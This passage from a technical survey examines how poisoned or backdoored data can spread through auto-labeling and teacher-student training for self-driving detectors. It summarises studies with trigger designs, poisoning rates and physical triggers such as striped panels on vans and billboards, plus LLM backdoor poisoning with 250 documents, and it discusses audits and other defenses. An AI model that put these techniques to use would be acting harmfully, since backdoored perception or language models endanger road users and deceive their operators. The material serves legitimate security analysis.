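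Most of the evidence comes from semi-supervised image classification, in which one network generates pseudo-labels while training on them. Many of the studies use a method called FixMatch, which combines supervised learning on a few labeled images with pseudo-labeling of unlabeled ones. The network classifies a lightly altered copy of each unlabeled image, perhaps flipped or slightly cropped. If its confidence passes a threshold, it uses the predicted class as the pseudo-label for training on a heavily altered copy of the same image. The pseudo-labels therefore change as the network learns, and a poisoned image has to keep its effect after heavy distortion.

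Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, exploited the changing labels. His attacker wants the network to misclassify one particular image, x\*. The attacker adds x\* to the unlabeled set, along with a series of blends between it and a labeled image x′ of the class the attacker wants:

x(α) = (1 − α) · x′ + α · x\*, with α running from 0 to 1

The network soon classifies x′ correctly, because a person labeled it. The first blend looks almost the same, so the network gives it the same pseudo-label. Training on that blend makes the network more confident about the next one, and so on up to x\*. Carlini checked this by recording the network's predictions after every epoch (one pass through the training data). In the run he shows, the network had learned the labeled end of the series after ten epochs and began assigning x\* the wrong class at about epoch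 80.

Carlini tested the attack eight times in each setting, against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch on CIFAR-10, SVHN (about 600,000 pictures of house numbers) and STL-10 (100,000 unlabeled photographs). The attack succeeded 67 percent of the time on average with 0.1 percent of the unlabeled images poisoned (50 images on CIFAR-10), and 91 percent of the time with 0.5 percent poisoned. The series of blends can't have gaps. When Carlini put too few images near x\*, the wrong label spread about nine-tenths of the way and stopped.

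The more accurate methods were also easier to attack. The attack rarely worked against four older methods, which classify only about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 correctly. Carlini thinks that better methods extract more from the unlabeled data, including the poison. When he raised the number of human labels on CIFAR-10 from 40 to 4,000, the attack's success against MixMatch fell from five of eight attempts to one, but against FixMatch it stayed at seven of eight.

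The attack in its current form doesn't suit roads because its blended images look like double exposures, which don't occur on real streets. Carlini also made more natural-looking intermediate images with an image generator, and nine of ten attempts succeeded with 1 percent of the data poisoned. But the attacker still has to supply image files and know one of the labeled images. Without that knowledge, about half the attempts gave x\* the chosen class, even with 1 percent poisoned, although x\* was always misclassified.

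A larger problem is that the attack targets one image, and a van on the road never produces the same image twice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, using poisoned training images that keep their correct labels. They gave an established attack, Witches' Brew, one view of a car and tested the poisoned classifier on the same car from many angles. The attack worked mainly at angles close to that view. Their improved version, which can use several views, succeeded 55 percent of the time when the background and lighting varied. So an attacker can target a physical object, but this attacker changes pixels directly in the training files.

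### Fooling the teacher

A backdoor is more useful to an attacker than one misclassified image because it works on any object that carries the trigger. In 2021, Yan and colleagues proposed DeHiB, a backdoor attack on semi-supervised learning. It takes images from many classes and adds faint noise computed to make a network classify them as the attacker's target class, then adds a trigger. If the network pseudo-labels all these images as the target class, the trigger is the one visible feature they share, so the network should learn to associate it with that class.

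DeHiB depends entirely on the pseudo-label. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, tested it on CIFAR-10 against five semi-supervised methods, with 0.2 percent of the training data poisoned. The attack succeeded 11 to 36 percent of the time when the attacker had the victim's own labeled images, and about 1 percent of the time otherwise. They report that raising the poisoned share to 10 percent barely helped. DeHiB's noise stops working when the training method crops, shifts or recolors the image, so the poisoned images get a mixture of labels. Those with the wrong pseudo-label weaken the attack, because the network learns from the mixture that the trigger doesn't predict the class.

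A finished teacher that labels each image once gives the attacker a fixed target. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that attackers should not rely on fooling the labeler, but their labelers were still training and received altered copies of each image. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, the attacker adds noise to photographs of deer until a clean teacher classifies them as frogs. The attacker then puts a small white square in the corner of each image and keeps only those that the teacher still classifies as frogs. Students train on these images along with ordinary ones. In the test, the square appears on ordinary deer photographs without the noise.

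The researchers ran some of these tests with the teacher's outputs as the only training signal, as with auto-labeled footage. When a standard method called PGD produced the noise, students classified 99 percent of the deer with the white square as frogs, compared with 3 percent for students trained without the poisoned images. Six of the eleven noise methods had success rates above 90 percent, while the weakest had a rate of 6 percent. The researchers' explanation is that a student learns whichever cue predicts "frog" most reliably, so the square alone has no effect if that cue is the noise.

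They also tried an attack that did not fool the teacher, putting the square on ordinary deer and changing the labels to "frog". It worked only when the student trained on both the labels and the teacher's outputs. As the teacher's share of the loss grew, the success rate fell to nearly zero, because the teacher kept classifying the deer correctly. A clean teacher therefore does counter an attacker who can only tamper with labels that the student uses alongside the teacher's outputs.

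In the main tests, the attacker poisoned as many images as there are deer in the CIFAR-10 training set, or a tenth of the set. The paper's lowest poisoning rate, 10 percent, is a share of the deer images, so it equals 1 percent of the whole set. At that rate the attack still succeeded about 75 percent of the time. Shrinking the student from 11 million parameters to 3 million did not affect the backdoor, which suggests that compressing a model for use in a car won't remove one.

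In a second test, the researchers used an image generator to make pictures that looked like chihuahuas to people but that the teacher classified as Egyptian cats. Students that learned only from the teacher classified 90 to 94 percent of real chihuahuas with a white square as cats. On ordinary images, two of the three students were about as accurate as unpoisoned ones, while the third's accuracy fell from 77 to 51 percent. This test matters more for driving than the one with noise because it shows that natural-looking images can also mislead a clean teacher.

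Doing the same to an offboard driving model would be much harder. The attacker in these experiments could check every image against the teacher, which an outsider can do only if the teacher is a public model. An attacker on the road would also need a real object that misleads the teacher for most of a recording. Running the detector at ten angles, as Waymo's 2021 pipeline did, should undo fragile disguises, much as cropping and recoloring undid DeHiB's noise. The disguise would also have to work from the front, the side and the rear, because an offboard model can use the whole recording.

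If it worked, though, the attacker would gain a lasting advantage. Suppose an elaborate covering that includes a striped panel makes the teacher label a van as a pile of construction material. The student might learn to associate the panel with construction material, and the attacker could later use the panel alone, which is cheap and inconspicuous. None of the experiments above tested this with 3D detectors.

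### Correct labels that teach the wrong cue

Shejwalkar and colleagues' own attack relies on correct pseudo-labels. They choose a target class, such as horses, and overlay a faint grid on a few unlabeled pictures of horses. The network eventually recognizes the horses, labels them correctly, and trains on images in which the same grid always appears with the label "horse". The grid is easier to learn than the varied appearance of real horses, so the network relies on it and later classifies images of other things as horses if they contain the grid.

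The attacker doesn't need to know the labeled images or the network's design. In most tests, Shejwalkar and colleagues poisoned 0.2 percent of the training data, which is 100 images on the two CIFAR datasets. The attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time in 14 of the 18 combinations of dataset and training method they report, and about 50 to 57 percent of the time in the other four. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.5 points, and in some cases rose.

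The grid must repeat across the whole image to work. A small square of bright pixels on the same kind of images succeeded only 1 to 30 percent of the time, because the training method often hides or crops out the part of the image containing the square. A panel on a van is more like the small square than the grid. Panels on all four sides, or a feature repeated along the body, might survive better. How heavily a company alters its training frames probably matters as much as how much poison they contain.

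When the labeling network was poor at recognizing the target class, it gave fewer poisoned images the right label, and the attack usually worked less well. Adding too much poison also weakened the attack, because some of the images then got other labels. The best range was about 0.2 to 0.4 percent. An accurate offboard teacher would help this attacker by removing these labeling errors.

Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, place these attacks within one framework. They argue that because attackers can't choose an image's label, they should design the image around its expected pseudo-label, the label the network is likely to give it. They put a trigger in all four corners of 500 CIFAR-10 images from one class (1 percent of the training set), distorted the images by different amounts, and trained with FixMatch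 using 250 labeled images. For comparison, they ran the same attack on ordinary supervised training, in which the images kept their true labels.

Without distortion, the attack succeeded 74 percent of the time against FixMatch and 33 percent against supervised training. With moderate distortion, it succeeded 94 and 83 percent of the time. With strong distortion, it failed against FixMatch but kept improving against supervised training. Connor and Emanuele explain the pattern by how distortion affects both the labels and how easy the images are to recognize. An undistorted picture of a ship gets the right label, but the ship is so clear that the network may rely little on the trigger. A moderately distorted ship usually gets the right label too but is harder to recognize, so the network relies more on the trigger. With strong distortion, the labels scatter across several classes, and the network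 learns to ignore the trigger.

In one test, replacing 25 of 500 moderately distorted images with strongly distorted ones slightly improved the attack, but replacing 125 made it fail. Something similar would apply to a street attacker who put a panel on vans. A few vans seen in poor conditions, for example in heavy rain or partly out of view, might strengthen the student's reliance on the panel, provided the teacher still labeled them as vans. Hindsight could help the attacker, because an offboard teacher can label a barely visible van correctly while the student can learn only from the poor view and the panel.

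These classifiers choose one class for a whole image. Detectors must also decide which regions contain no object, and this gives an attacker a simpler way to hide objects from them. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, poisoned the training images of four object detectors without changing any labels. In one attack, they scattered small patches of random noise over the backgrounds. Training pushes a detector's confidence toward zero wherever the labels show no object, so the detector learns to treat the patch as background. It may then miss a person or car with the patch on it.

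They used COCO, whose training set has about 118,000 photographs, and measured the attack's success only on objects that the same detector had found without the patch. The patch could cover at most 4 percent of the object's box. With 10 percent of the images poisoned, YOLOv3 missed 94 percent of the objects with a patch, and YOLOv8 missed 86 percent. Faster R-CNN and DETR, which have different designs, missed 77 and 51 percent even with every training image poisoned. Detectors trained on clean data missed at most 7 percent. On YOLOv3, poisoning 5 percent of the images was about as effective as poisoning 10 percent, but with 1 percent poisoned, the detector missed only 44 percent of the objects.

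The reverse attack needed far less poisoned data. Cheng and colleagues put the patch on every hair dryer in the training set, which changed about 190 images, or 0.16 percent of the total. The detectors then reported a hair dryer at 92 to 99 percent of the patches placed on empty background. Standard AP fell by less than one point in both attacks. An attacker who wants false detections can therefore choose a class with only a few hundred examples and poison all of them. In an attack on a driving company, strollers or horse riders would be more realistic candidates than vans.

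This result carries over most directly to auto-labeling. People drew the COCO labels, but a clean teacher that drew the same boxes would have produced the same training set. The patches hardly affected detectors trained on clean data, so a clean teacher would probably label the patched images correctly. When Cheng and colleagues ran their poisoned detector on driving photographs from the BDD dataset, it missed 98 percent of the patched objects and detected a false hair dryer at 91 percent of the patches on background. The backdoors' success rates also stayed above 90 percent after further training on 21,000 clean images. However, the researchers added every patch digitally, in both training and testing, so the results provide little evidence about how a printed patch would look in rain, at an angle or 50 meters away.

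An attacker could make the student miss vans by putting striped panels on fences, verges and empty lots, without hiding a van from the teacher, since the correct label for each panel is that no vehicle is there. This works only if the company trains the student on the space outside the boxes, and the STELLAR paper does not make clear whether Waymo does so in pre-training. The number of panels is another obstacle. At least in the YOLOv3 tests, a strong effect required poisoning several percent of all images, which is a lot of footage for a fleet.

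The Mirage attack had a comparable result on lidar. Cars with an added cluster of points kept their correct boxes, and the detector later mistook most pedestrians and cyclists with the cluster for cars. A good teacher would presumably have given those cars the same boxes, so the poison should also work on auto-labeled footage.

### Changing the roadside

Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, tested an attack that alters only the surroundings. In CARLA, an open driving simulator, they trained a network to classify traffic lights as red, yellow or green. It was 99.6 percent accurate in the simulated town where it was first trained but only 65.5 percent accurate in a second town, so the company in this scenario has good reason to collect local data and retrain. Retraining with clean data from the second town raised accuracy to 98 percent.

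The attacker rents electronic billboards beside some of the second town's 37 traffic lights. While the company is collecting data, each billboard shows a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. Honest people label every light correctly. After the company has retrained the network, the attacker changes which animal goes with which color. Accuracy at the lights with billboards fell as follows:

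| Lights with billboards during training | Accuracy after the switch, same lights | Accuracy after the switch, billboards at different lights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% | 73% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% | 63% |
| 37 of 37 | 34% | |

The last column shows that moving the billboards a few meters or changing their pictures made little difference, so the network had learned something general about the billboards rather than memorizing a few intersections. The 98 percent figure comes from a test with billboards present, so they did not confuse a network that had trained without them. Networks trained with billboards never relied on them completely, even in the last row. After the switch, every billboard showed the wrong animal, so a network that followed only the animals would have been wrong every time.

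The attack doesn't depend on human labeling, because an accurate offboard model would write the same labels. It is physically plausible, since billboards often stand at intersections, though someone would have to synchronize each one with its traffic light. Patel and colleagues ran it only in simulation, and three of 37 lights is a large share. Training one network on footage from many cities would heavily dilute the attack. A company that adapts a network to a single new town, as the scenario assumes, would be most exposed.

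An attacker who can place only ordinary objects has less control than one with synchronized billboards, but many of the correlations an attacker could use don't depend on timing. Panels on parked vans stay where they are, and a delivery firm's vehicles carry the same markings everywhere. Even without an attacker, if nearly every example of a rare vehicle in the footage comes from one company's fleet, the student may learn to recognize the logo instead of the vehicle.

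### Fixed teachers and retrained teachers

In semi-supervised learning, the network being trained also produces the labels, so its errors can grow during training. In a driving company's labeling run, the offboard teacher usually stays fixed, whatever the footage contains. Only some of the attacks depend on this difference. The judgments below are inferences, except where the experiment used fixed labels or a fixed teacher.

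| Attack | With a fixed offboard teacher | When the teacher is retrained on its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini: series of blended images | Fails, because the teacher's label for the target image never changes | Can return |
| DeHiB: noise that misleads the labeler | Depends on whether the noise fools the teacher | Must also fool the retrained teacher |
| Deer with noise and a white square | Works, if the attacker can test images on the teacher | Must also fool the retrained teacher |
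| Shejwalkar and colleagues: faint grid on one class | Works | Works, and the teacher may learn the trigger |
| Connor and Emanuele: distorted images with a trigger | Weaker, but still works with mild distortion | Could regain strength |
| Cheng and colleagues: patches on objects or background | Works | Works, and the teacher may learn the trigger |
| Patel and colleagues: billboards | Works | Works, and the teacher may learn the correlation |

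Carlini's attack needs a labeler that is still training. A teacher that has finished training would classify x\* as it did before the poisoning, probably correctly, and would switch from one class to the other somewhere along the series of blends. The student would learn roughly the same boundary, which would not help the attacker.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested the faint grid trigger with fixed, correct labels, adding it to 0.2 percent of the training images. The attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.8 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When training also used heavy image alterations, those rates were 88.9 and 80.2 percent. An accurate fixed teacher would produce nearly the same labels, so this attack doesn't require a changing labeler.

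Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests of an earlier attack, Narcissus, suggest that a fixed teacher could make some attacks easier. Narcissus adds faint noise to images of the target class, computed to raise the score a network gives that class. It almost never worked against semi-supervised training. With fixed correct labels, it succeeded 99.5 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 92.1 percent on CIFAR-100, even with heavy alterations to the images. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that a network still in training fails to give the noisy images their correct label. A finished teacher should label them correctly more often, so an attack that fails in semi-supervised tests could still work against a company's own pipeline. Narcissus does require the attacker to edit the image files, and the noise would be hard to reproduce on a real van.

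The distorted images are a mixed case. In Connor and Emanuele's experiments, the attack's success rate against FixMatch stayed low for much of the training and then jumped. At the same time, nearly all the poisoned images switched to the target class, including many that the network had confidently placed elsewhere. The partly learned backdoor was changing the labels of images that then trained it further. A fixed teacher's labels don't change, so an image that it first puts in another class stays there and keeps weakening the trigger. The closest comparison is their supervised run, where undistorted images with a trigger gave a success rate of 33 percent, compared with 74 percent against FixMatch. That run differed in other ways too, such as how the learning rate changed, so the changing labels don't explain the whole gap.

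If the teacher is retrained on its own labels, the labeler changes over time again, only more slowly. Carlini tested a similar situation. He trained a network to completion on half of the unlabeled data and gave its weights to the attacker, who then poisoned images in the other half, equal to 0.1 percent of the whole unlabeled set. Training resumed on the new data. The attacker could start the series from an image very close to x\* that the network already misclassified, so the wrong label had less distance to spread. Carlini found this more effective than the original attack, and the target image changed class very quickly. A driving company would face the equivalent if its teacher trained on last year's auto-labels before labeling this year's footage and an attacker had somehow obtained the teacher's weights.

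If the poison is correctly labeled, a teacher retrained on the same footage as the students can learn the same false cue. It would then start to mislabel objects with the trigger, even though nobody had touched its seed set or its weights. The effect over repeated rounds depends on how much human-labeled data goes into each one.

Waymo's published pipelines largely avoid both problems, because the 2021 teacher and the offboard labeler for STELLAR learned from human labels. The company's August 2026 post does not make clear whether its auto-labelers are among the models it retrains on difficult cases.

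## How far a planted error spreads across a fleet-sized dataset

A backdoored teacher writes wrong labels only where the trigger appears, and later steps in the pipeline remove some of them. The number that reach the student is roughly

poisoned examples = N × f × s × k

Here N is the number of examples the teacher labels, f is the share that contain the trigger, s is the teacher's attack success rate on those examples, and k is the share of the resulting wrong labels that pass the filter. A filter can't restore missing boxes, so for those k is the share that tracking also fails to restore.

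### Counting the wrong labels

Waymo's 50 million STELLAR examples give a realistic N. No company has published the other three values, so those in this table are illustrative. They are based on the teacher mislabeling nine in ten triggered examples (s = 0.9) and half of the wrong labels surviving (k = 0.5).

| | Trigger in 1 of 100,000 examples | Trigger in 1 of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with the trigger | 500 | 50,000 |
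| Wrong labels from the teacher | 450 | 45,000 |
| Wrong labels that reach the student | 225 | 22,500 |
| Share of all 50 million examples | 0.00045% | 0.045% |

At one ten-second clip per example, 500 examples are about 83 minutes of footage and 50,000 are about 139 hours. An attacker might get 83 minutes by keeping a few vans with striped panels on streets that fleet cars use every day. Getting 139 hours would probably require panels on a large delivery fleet, or a trigger that is already common.

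Both shares are lower than in nearly all the experiments on images and lidar, which rarely poisoned less than 0.1 percent of the data. But some of those attacks worked with 100 poisoned images or fewer, because the datasets were small. So the risk depends heavily on whether a network responds to the number of poisoned examples or to their share.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the dataset comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each a snippet of ordinary writing followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish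 after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues then continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, this time planting a switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the success rate again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into each batch (the group of examples behind one weight update). They suspect that the model needs a certain number of updates that contain poison. If so, fleet data would suit an attacker, since 225 examples scattered over the roughly 50,000 updates of STELLAR's pre-training would nearly all fall in different batches.

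The figure of 250 does not establish a threshold for driving detectors. The trigger in these tests was a string with no other meaning, and every document containing it taught the same behavior. A striped panel, by contrast, appears on a van, and the student also learns from millions of other vans.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a reason to expect larger datasets to tolerate more poisoned examples. Suppose that even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a particular input right. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N examples, no defense can guarantee the right answer against more than about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that, beyond this limit, a random sample of n examples will probably include a poisoned one. If n is 1,000, a dataset of 50 million could tolerate about 50,000 poisoned examples. If n is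 a million, it could tolerate only about 50. The limit is therefore lowest for objects that are hard to learn.

The conjecture is compatible with Souly and colleagues' results because it concerns the best possible defense, while they used ordinary training, which may fail with far less poison than the best defense could tolerate. A company can't assume that a very large dataset will dilute the poison enough.

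### What raises or lowers the effect

The count leaves out triggered examples with correct labels. Suppose the planted error in the table's first column is a missing box. The teacher labels 50 of the 500 striped vans correctly and tracking restores the boxes of 225 more, so 275 have boxes and 225 don't. A student that learned to treat striped vans as a separate case would then be trained to give "van" a probability of about 0.55, which is lower than for other vans but would still count as a detection at a threshold of 0.3. This backdoor would work well in the student only if most of the missing boxes stayed missing.

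With the same numbers, the harm is greater if the planted error is a wrong class, because the filter can discard a wrong label but can't correct it. The student would train on 225 vans with the wrong class, 50 with the right one, and 225 with no box.

How a company selects footage also changes the result. Suppose it keeps 1 percent of ordinary clips for a second round of training, but half of the clips with a striped van, because its teacher and onboard detector label them differently. About 500,000 clips remain, of which 250 contain the trigger, and about 112 of those carry the planted error. Selection has halved the number of poisoned examples but multiplied their share by 50. This helps the attacker little if Souly and colleagues' result carries over to detectors, but a great deal if the share matters.

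Counting every copy of a poisoned example overstates the size of an attack. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) tested an attack that damages an image classifier with a single poisoned image. One copy raised the classifier's error to 54.8 percent, but the error was 41.1 percent with either 100 or 500 copies. The attack aimed to cause general errors rather than plant a backdoor, but for both kinds of attack, the variety of poisoned examples probably matters more than the number of copies. A parked van that appears in 200 consecutive frames is closer to one poisoned example than to 200.

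STELLAR takes only one moment from each clip, which removes most of this repetition. Some remains because fleet cars drive the same streets repeatedly. In the STELLAR paper, Li and colleagues found that each increase in data improved the model less than the one before. They attribute this partly to the quality of the auto-labels and partly to redundancy in driving data, even between separate clips. If all 225 poisoned examples show one van outside one shop, the student may learn something about that van or that street and never connect the error with the panel. The risk therefore probably depends more on the number of different vans, places and viewing angles than on the number of clips.

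### Random mistakes and consistent ones

A fleet-sized dataset contains far more accidental label errors than planted ones. If the teacher mislabels 1 percent of 50 million examples, it makes 500,000 errors, compared with the 225 or 22,500 planted errors in the table. Student models still learn well from such data because many of the accidental errors cancel out.

*Who Said What* (2017) tested how wrong labels affect a network learning to read handwritten digits from 50,000 images. The researchers replaced some of the labels with wrong digits chosen at random. The network's error rate was 1.01 percent with correct labels, 2.29 percent with half of the labels wrong, and only 8.23 percent with 80 percent wrong.

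A network can learn to recognize digits even when 80 percent of its training labels are wrong, if the errors are spread evenly across the other digits. A fifth of the images of a 4 are still labeled "4", while each of the nine other digits gets about 9 percent of the labels. The right answer remains the most common one, so a network that learns the frequencies will still choose it. If all the wrong labels had been "9", the network would have learned to call a 4 a 9. *Who Said What* accordingly limits its claim to teachers whose errors are random.

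Boxes work in a similar way. If half of the labels for similar vans are 30 centimeters too far forward and half are 30 centimeters too far back, the student's best prediction is the true position. If all of them are 30 centimeters too far forward, its best prediction is off by the same amount.

*Narrowing the Gap* (2022) measured this difference on COCO. With the original labels, the detector's AP was 38.5. Random errors in the position and size of the boxes lowered it to 37.1. Errors of the same nominal size that always made the boxes too large lowered it to 34.6, and errors that always made them too small lowered it to 34.1. The one-sided errors lowered AP roughly three times as much as the random ones.

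The damage was also hard to see at a loose overlap threshold. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, AP fell from 57.3 to between 56.4 and 56.9. At 0.75, it fell from 41.6 to 40.6 with random errors, but to about 37.5 with one-sided errors. A company that scored its detectors only at a loose threshold could miss a consistent error in box size even if it affected every object in the dataset.

For other kinds of error, most studies have tested only random noise. Chadwick and Newman (2019), in *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, corrupted the labels of the KITTI driving dataset and measured AP on cars, which was 0.629 with the original labels.

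| Error added to the training labels | Probability 25% | Probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Missing boxes | 0.593 | 0.518 |
| Boxes shifted and resized | 0.577 | 0.502 |
| An extra box in the image | 0.560 | 0.587 |
| Wrong classes throughout the image | 0.506 | 0.385 |
| All three kinds of box error | 0.457 | 0.317 |

The detector kept more than four-fifths of its AP when half the boxes were missing. Wrong classes did the most damage of any single error. They were the least random error, because each class was always replaced with the same other class. But Chadwick and Newman warn against comparing the rows closely, since some errors apply to a whole image and others to one box. Extra boxes did less harm at 50 percent than at 25, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

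Other studies rank the errors differently. In *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024), up to 60 percent missing or extra labels lowered the detector's mean AP by less than two points, while errors in 30 percent of the boxes cut it nearly in half. A small shift removes most of the overlap when objects are tiny. In *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022), random wrong classes did the most harm on COCO, followed by extra boxes and then missing ones. Detectors generally cope well with randomly missing boxes, so accidental omissions are less worrying.

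This evidence is less reassuring about planted errors, which are not random. The detector that Griffin and colleagues trained on YOLO-World's labels failed completely on motorcycles, as it did on riders, because YOLO-World had almost never labeled a motorcycle. Its AP on motorcycles was zero, compared with 0.320 for a detector trained on human labels.

However, a student doesn't always copy a teacher's consistent mistakes. *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023) examined language models trained on the outputs of larger ones, whose errors were not random. During training, the students sometimes produced better answers than their training labels, and they matched the teacher's more accurate labels sooner than its less accurate ones. The effect was stronger when the teacher had labeled much more data than people had, as in a fleet dataset.

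Chadwick and Newman describe a mechanism that would explain this. Networks tend to learn simple patterns that hold across many examples before they memorize exceptions, so they learn wrong labels slowly unless those labels form a stronger pattern of their own. When a teacher misses a van because of glare, low sun and an odd angle, the student has trouble finding a rule that predicts the omission, so it mostly learns that vans get boxes. A trigger supplies that rule, because the box is missing whenever the panel is visible. So a student may correct many of its teacher's accidental errors and still learn the planted one.

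### When a teacher trains on its own labels

If a company retrains its teacher on auto-labels, the teacher's mistakes become part of its training data. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studied this in image classifiers that label images while still training. Confirmation bias is the tendency of such a network to fit its own wrong predictions, become more certain of them and resist correction.

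One study trained a network on CIFAR-10 with human labels for only 500 images. When the network learned from its own predictions on the rest without any safeguard, its error rate was 52.4 percent. A network trained on the 500 labeled images alone had an error rate of about 44 percent, though under somewhat different settings, so the self-labeled images may have made the network less accurate. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which makes a network less overconfident, lowered the error to 32.1 percent. Also including at least 16 human-labeled images in each batch of 100, up from about one, lowered it to 13.7 percent.

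With 4,000 human labels, the unprotected network's error rate was only 11.4 percent, and both safeguards together reduced it to 6.9 percent. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias rises abruptly as human labels become scarce. People labeled about 1 percent of the data in Arazo and colleagues' harder test, which may be close to Waymo's share. But a detector can learn far more about vans from Waymo's 600,000 human-labeled clips than a classifier can learn about ten classes from 500 small pictures. Human labels are likely to be scarce only for unusual objects, including vans with a trigger. If people labeled 1 percent of clips at random, they would label about five of the 500 clips with striped panels.

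How strongly an error persists also depends on how the new model starts. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) points out that a student that already matches its teacher exactly gets no signal to change from the teacher's soft labels. The loss therefore gives it no reason to correct a mistake the two share. The method distorts the student's images and randomly disables parts of its network, so that it has to do more than reproduce the teacher. This noise was important in letting the student outperform the teacher. A related design continuously updates the teacher as a moving average of its student's weights. *CLS* (2022) warns that the close link between the two can accumulate errors and make a misclassification irreversible.

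Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, calculated how far a bias can grow over many rounds. In each round, the training data gains h human-labeled examples and a machine-labeled ones, and a new model trains on everything so far. Suppose that training never makes the model's bias differ from that of its training data by more than δ. Then, after any number of rounds, the bias differs from that of the human labels by at most

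(h + a)/h × δ

If δ is half a percentage point and people supply half of the new labels, the limit on drift is one point. If they supply 1 percent, the limit is 50 points, which is too high to be useful. These are worst cases, and the actual drift may be much smaller. The formula also assumes that the human labels are right. If an attacker has poisoned the seed set, the formula only limits drift from that poisoned starting point.

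In Taori and Hashimoto's image-classification experiment, retraining raised both accuracy and bias. A company that tracked only overall AP could see each new teacher improve and miss that it was getting worse on one kind of van.

Hard labels can amplify a bias. Suppose two-thirds of the health workers in a set of photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the photographs shows which is which. A classifier that always gives its most likely answer labels all of them "nurse", so the next training set contains too many nurses. A classifier that answers "nurse" two-thirds of the time keeps the proportion the same.

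A permissive confidence filter can remove planted omissions while strengthening planted false boxes. Suppose the planted error omits boxes for striped vans, but the retrained teacher scores the vans at 0.55 and the filter keeps every box above 0.3. All of the vans then get their boxes in the next round, and the omission disappears. It would survive only if the teacher had learned to miss most striped vans. But if the teacher gives a phantom vehicle a score of 0.35 whenever a panel leans against a fence, the filter will keep the box every time, and the next teacher will train on it as a certain label. Nobody has tested this on driving detectors, where tracking and several views of each object would complicate it.

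### Several students and a shared test set

A company that trains several models on one set of auto-labels exposes them all to the same planted errors. The models may not learn the errors equally well, as with the student models in BackWeak, but those that do learn them will fail on the same vans.

This undermines the common safeguard of checking one model with another. If two detectors each miss 5 percent of vans for unrelated reasons, they will both miss the same van only 0.25 percent of the time. But if both learned from the same labels to overlook striped vans, the second will often miss the same vans as the first. In *CLS*, two networks that trained on each other's labels made increasingly similar predictions, even though their weights remained quite different. Different weights or designs are therefore weak evidence that two models make independent mistakes.

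If a company replaces a corrupted teacher but keeps its old auto-labels, any detector later trained on them may learn the fault.

Auto-labeled test data can hide a fault that engineers would normally expect testing to catch. Suppose the same teacher labels both the training and the test footage and omits striped vans from both. The test then counts a detected striped van as a false detection and a missed one as no error, so on those examples a student that learned the fault scores better than one that didn't. The effect on overall AP would be tiny, since so few test examples contain the trigger.

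Chadwick and Newman found a milder version of this problem with ordinary errors. They recorded their own driving footage and used an existing detector to label 17,553 frames for training and 5,015 for testing. Because the automatic test labels might share the training labels' systematic biases, they also had a person label a subset of the test frames. A new detector trained on the automatic labels scored an AP of 0.528 on the auto-labeled test frames, but only 0.302 on the hand-labeled subset. Part of the gap arose because the person could also use images from a zoom camera and marked many very small objects.

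Which training method scored better also depended on the test set. Chadwick and Newman compared ordinary training with co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each helps the other skip labels that look wrong. On the auto-labeled frames, the standard form of co-teaching scored slightly lower than ordinary training, 0.517 against 0.528. On the hand-labeled frames it scored slightly higher, 0.321 against 0.302. These small differences could be chance. They would also be expected if the automatic test labels contained the labeling model's mistakes and co-teaching made the detector less likely to copy them.

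Human-labeled test sets have errors too, and *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) found real ones in several commonly used sets. But a striped panel is unlikely to make a person overlook a van, so human errors would rarely match the student's. Waymo, whose Critic models help build its evaluation datasets, has not said how many of its test labels come from people.

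## Finding and removing poisoned labels, teachers and students

A company can look for poisoning in the labels before training, in the teacher model that produced them, or in the trained student model. Researchers have tested defenses for all three, but mostly on image classifiers and often against attackers who did not try to evade them.

### Random audits by people

The simplest check is for people to inspect a random sample of the auto-labels. If a share r of the labels is wrong, a sample of n labels contains no wrong ones with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so a sample of about 3/r labels has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one wrong label. If 225 of 50 million examples had planted errors, a share of 0.00045 percent, an auditor would need to inspect about 670,000 examples for the same chance. If planted errors were a hundred times more common, about 6,700 would be enough.

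The larger audit is feasible. At a minute per example, it would take about 11,000 hours, or 11 hours for each person on a labeling team the size of Tesla's in 2021. Recognizing the planted errors is harder. A sample of 670,000 would contain three of them on average, and if the teacher also mislabels 1 percent of examples by accident, the auditors would find about 6,700 ordinary errors too. They could not tell a missing box on a striped van from any other missing box unless they sorted the errors by what the objects have in common.

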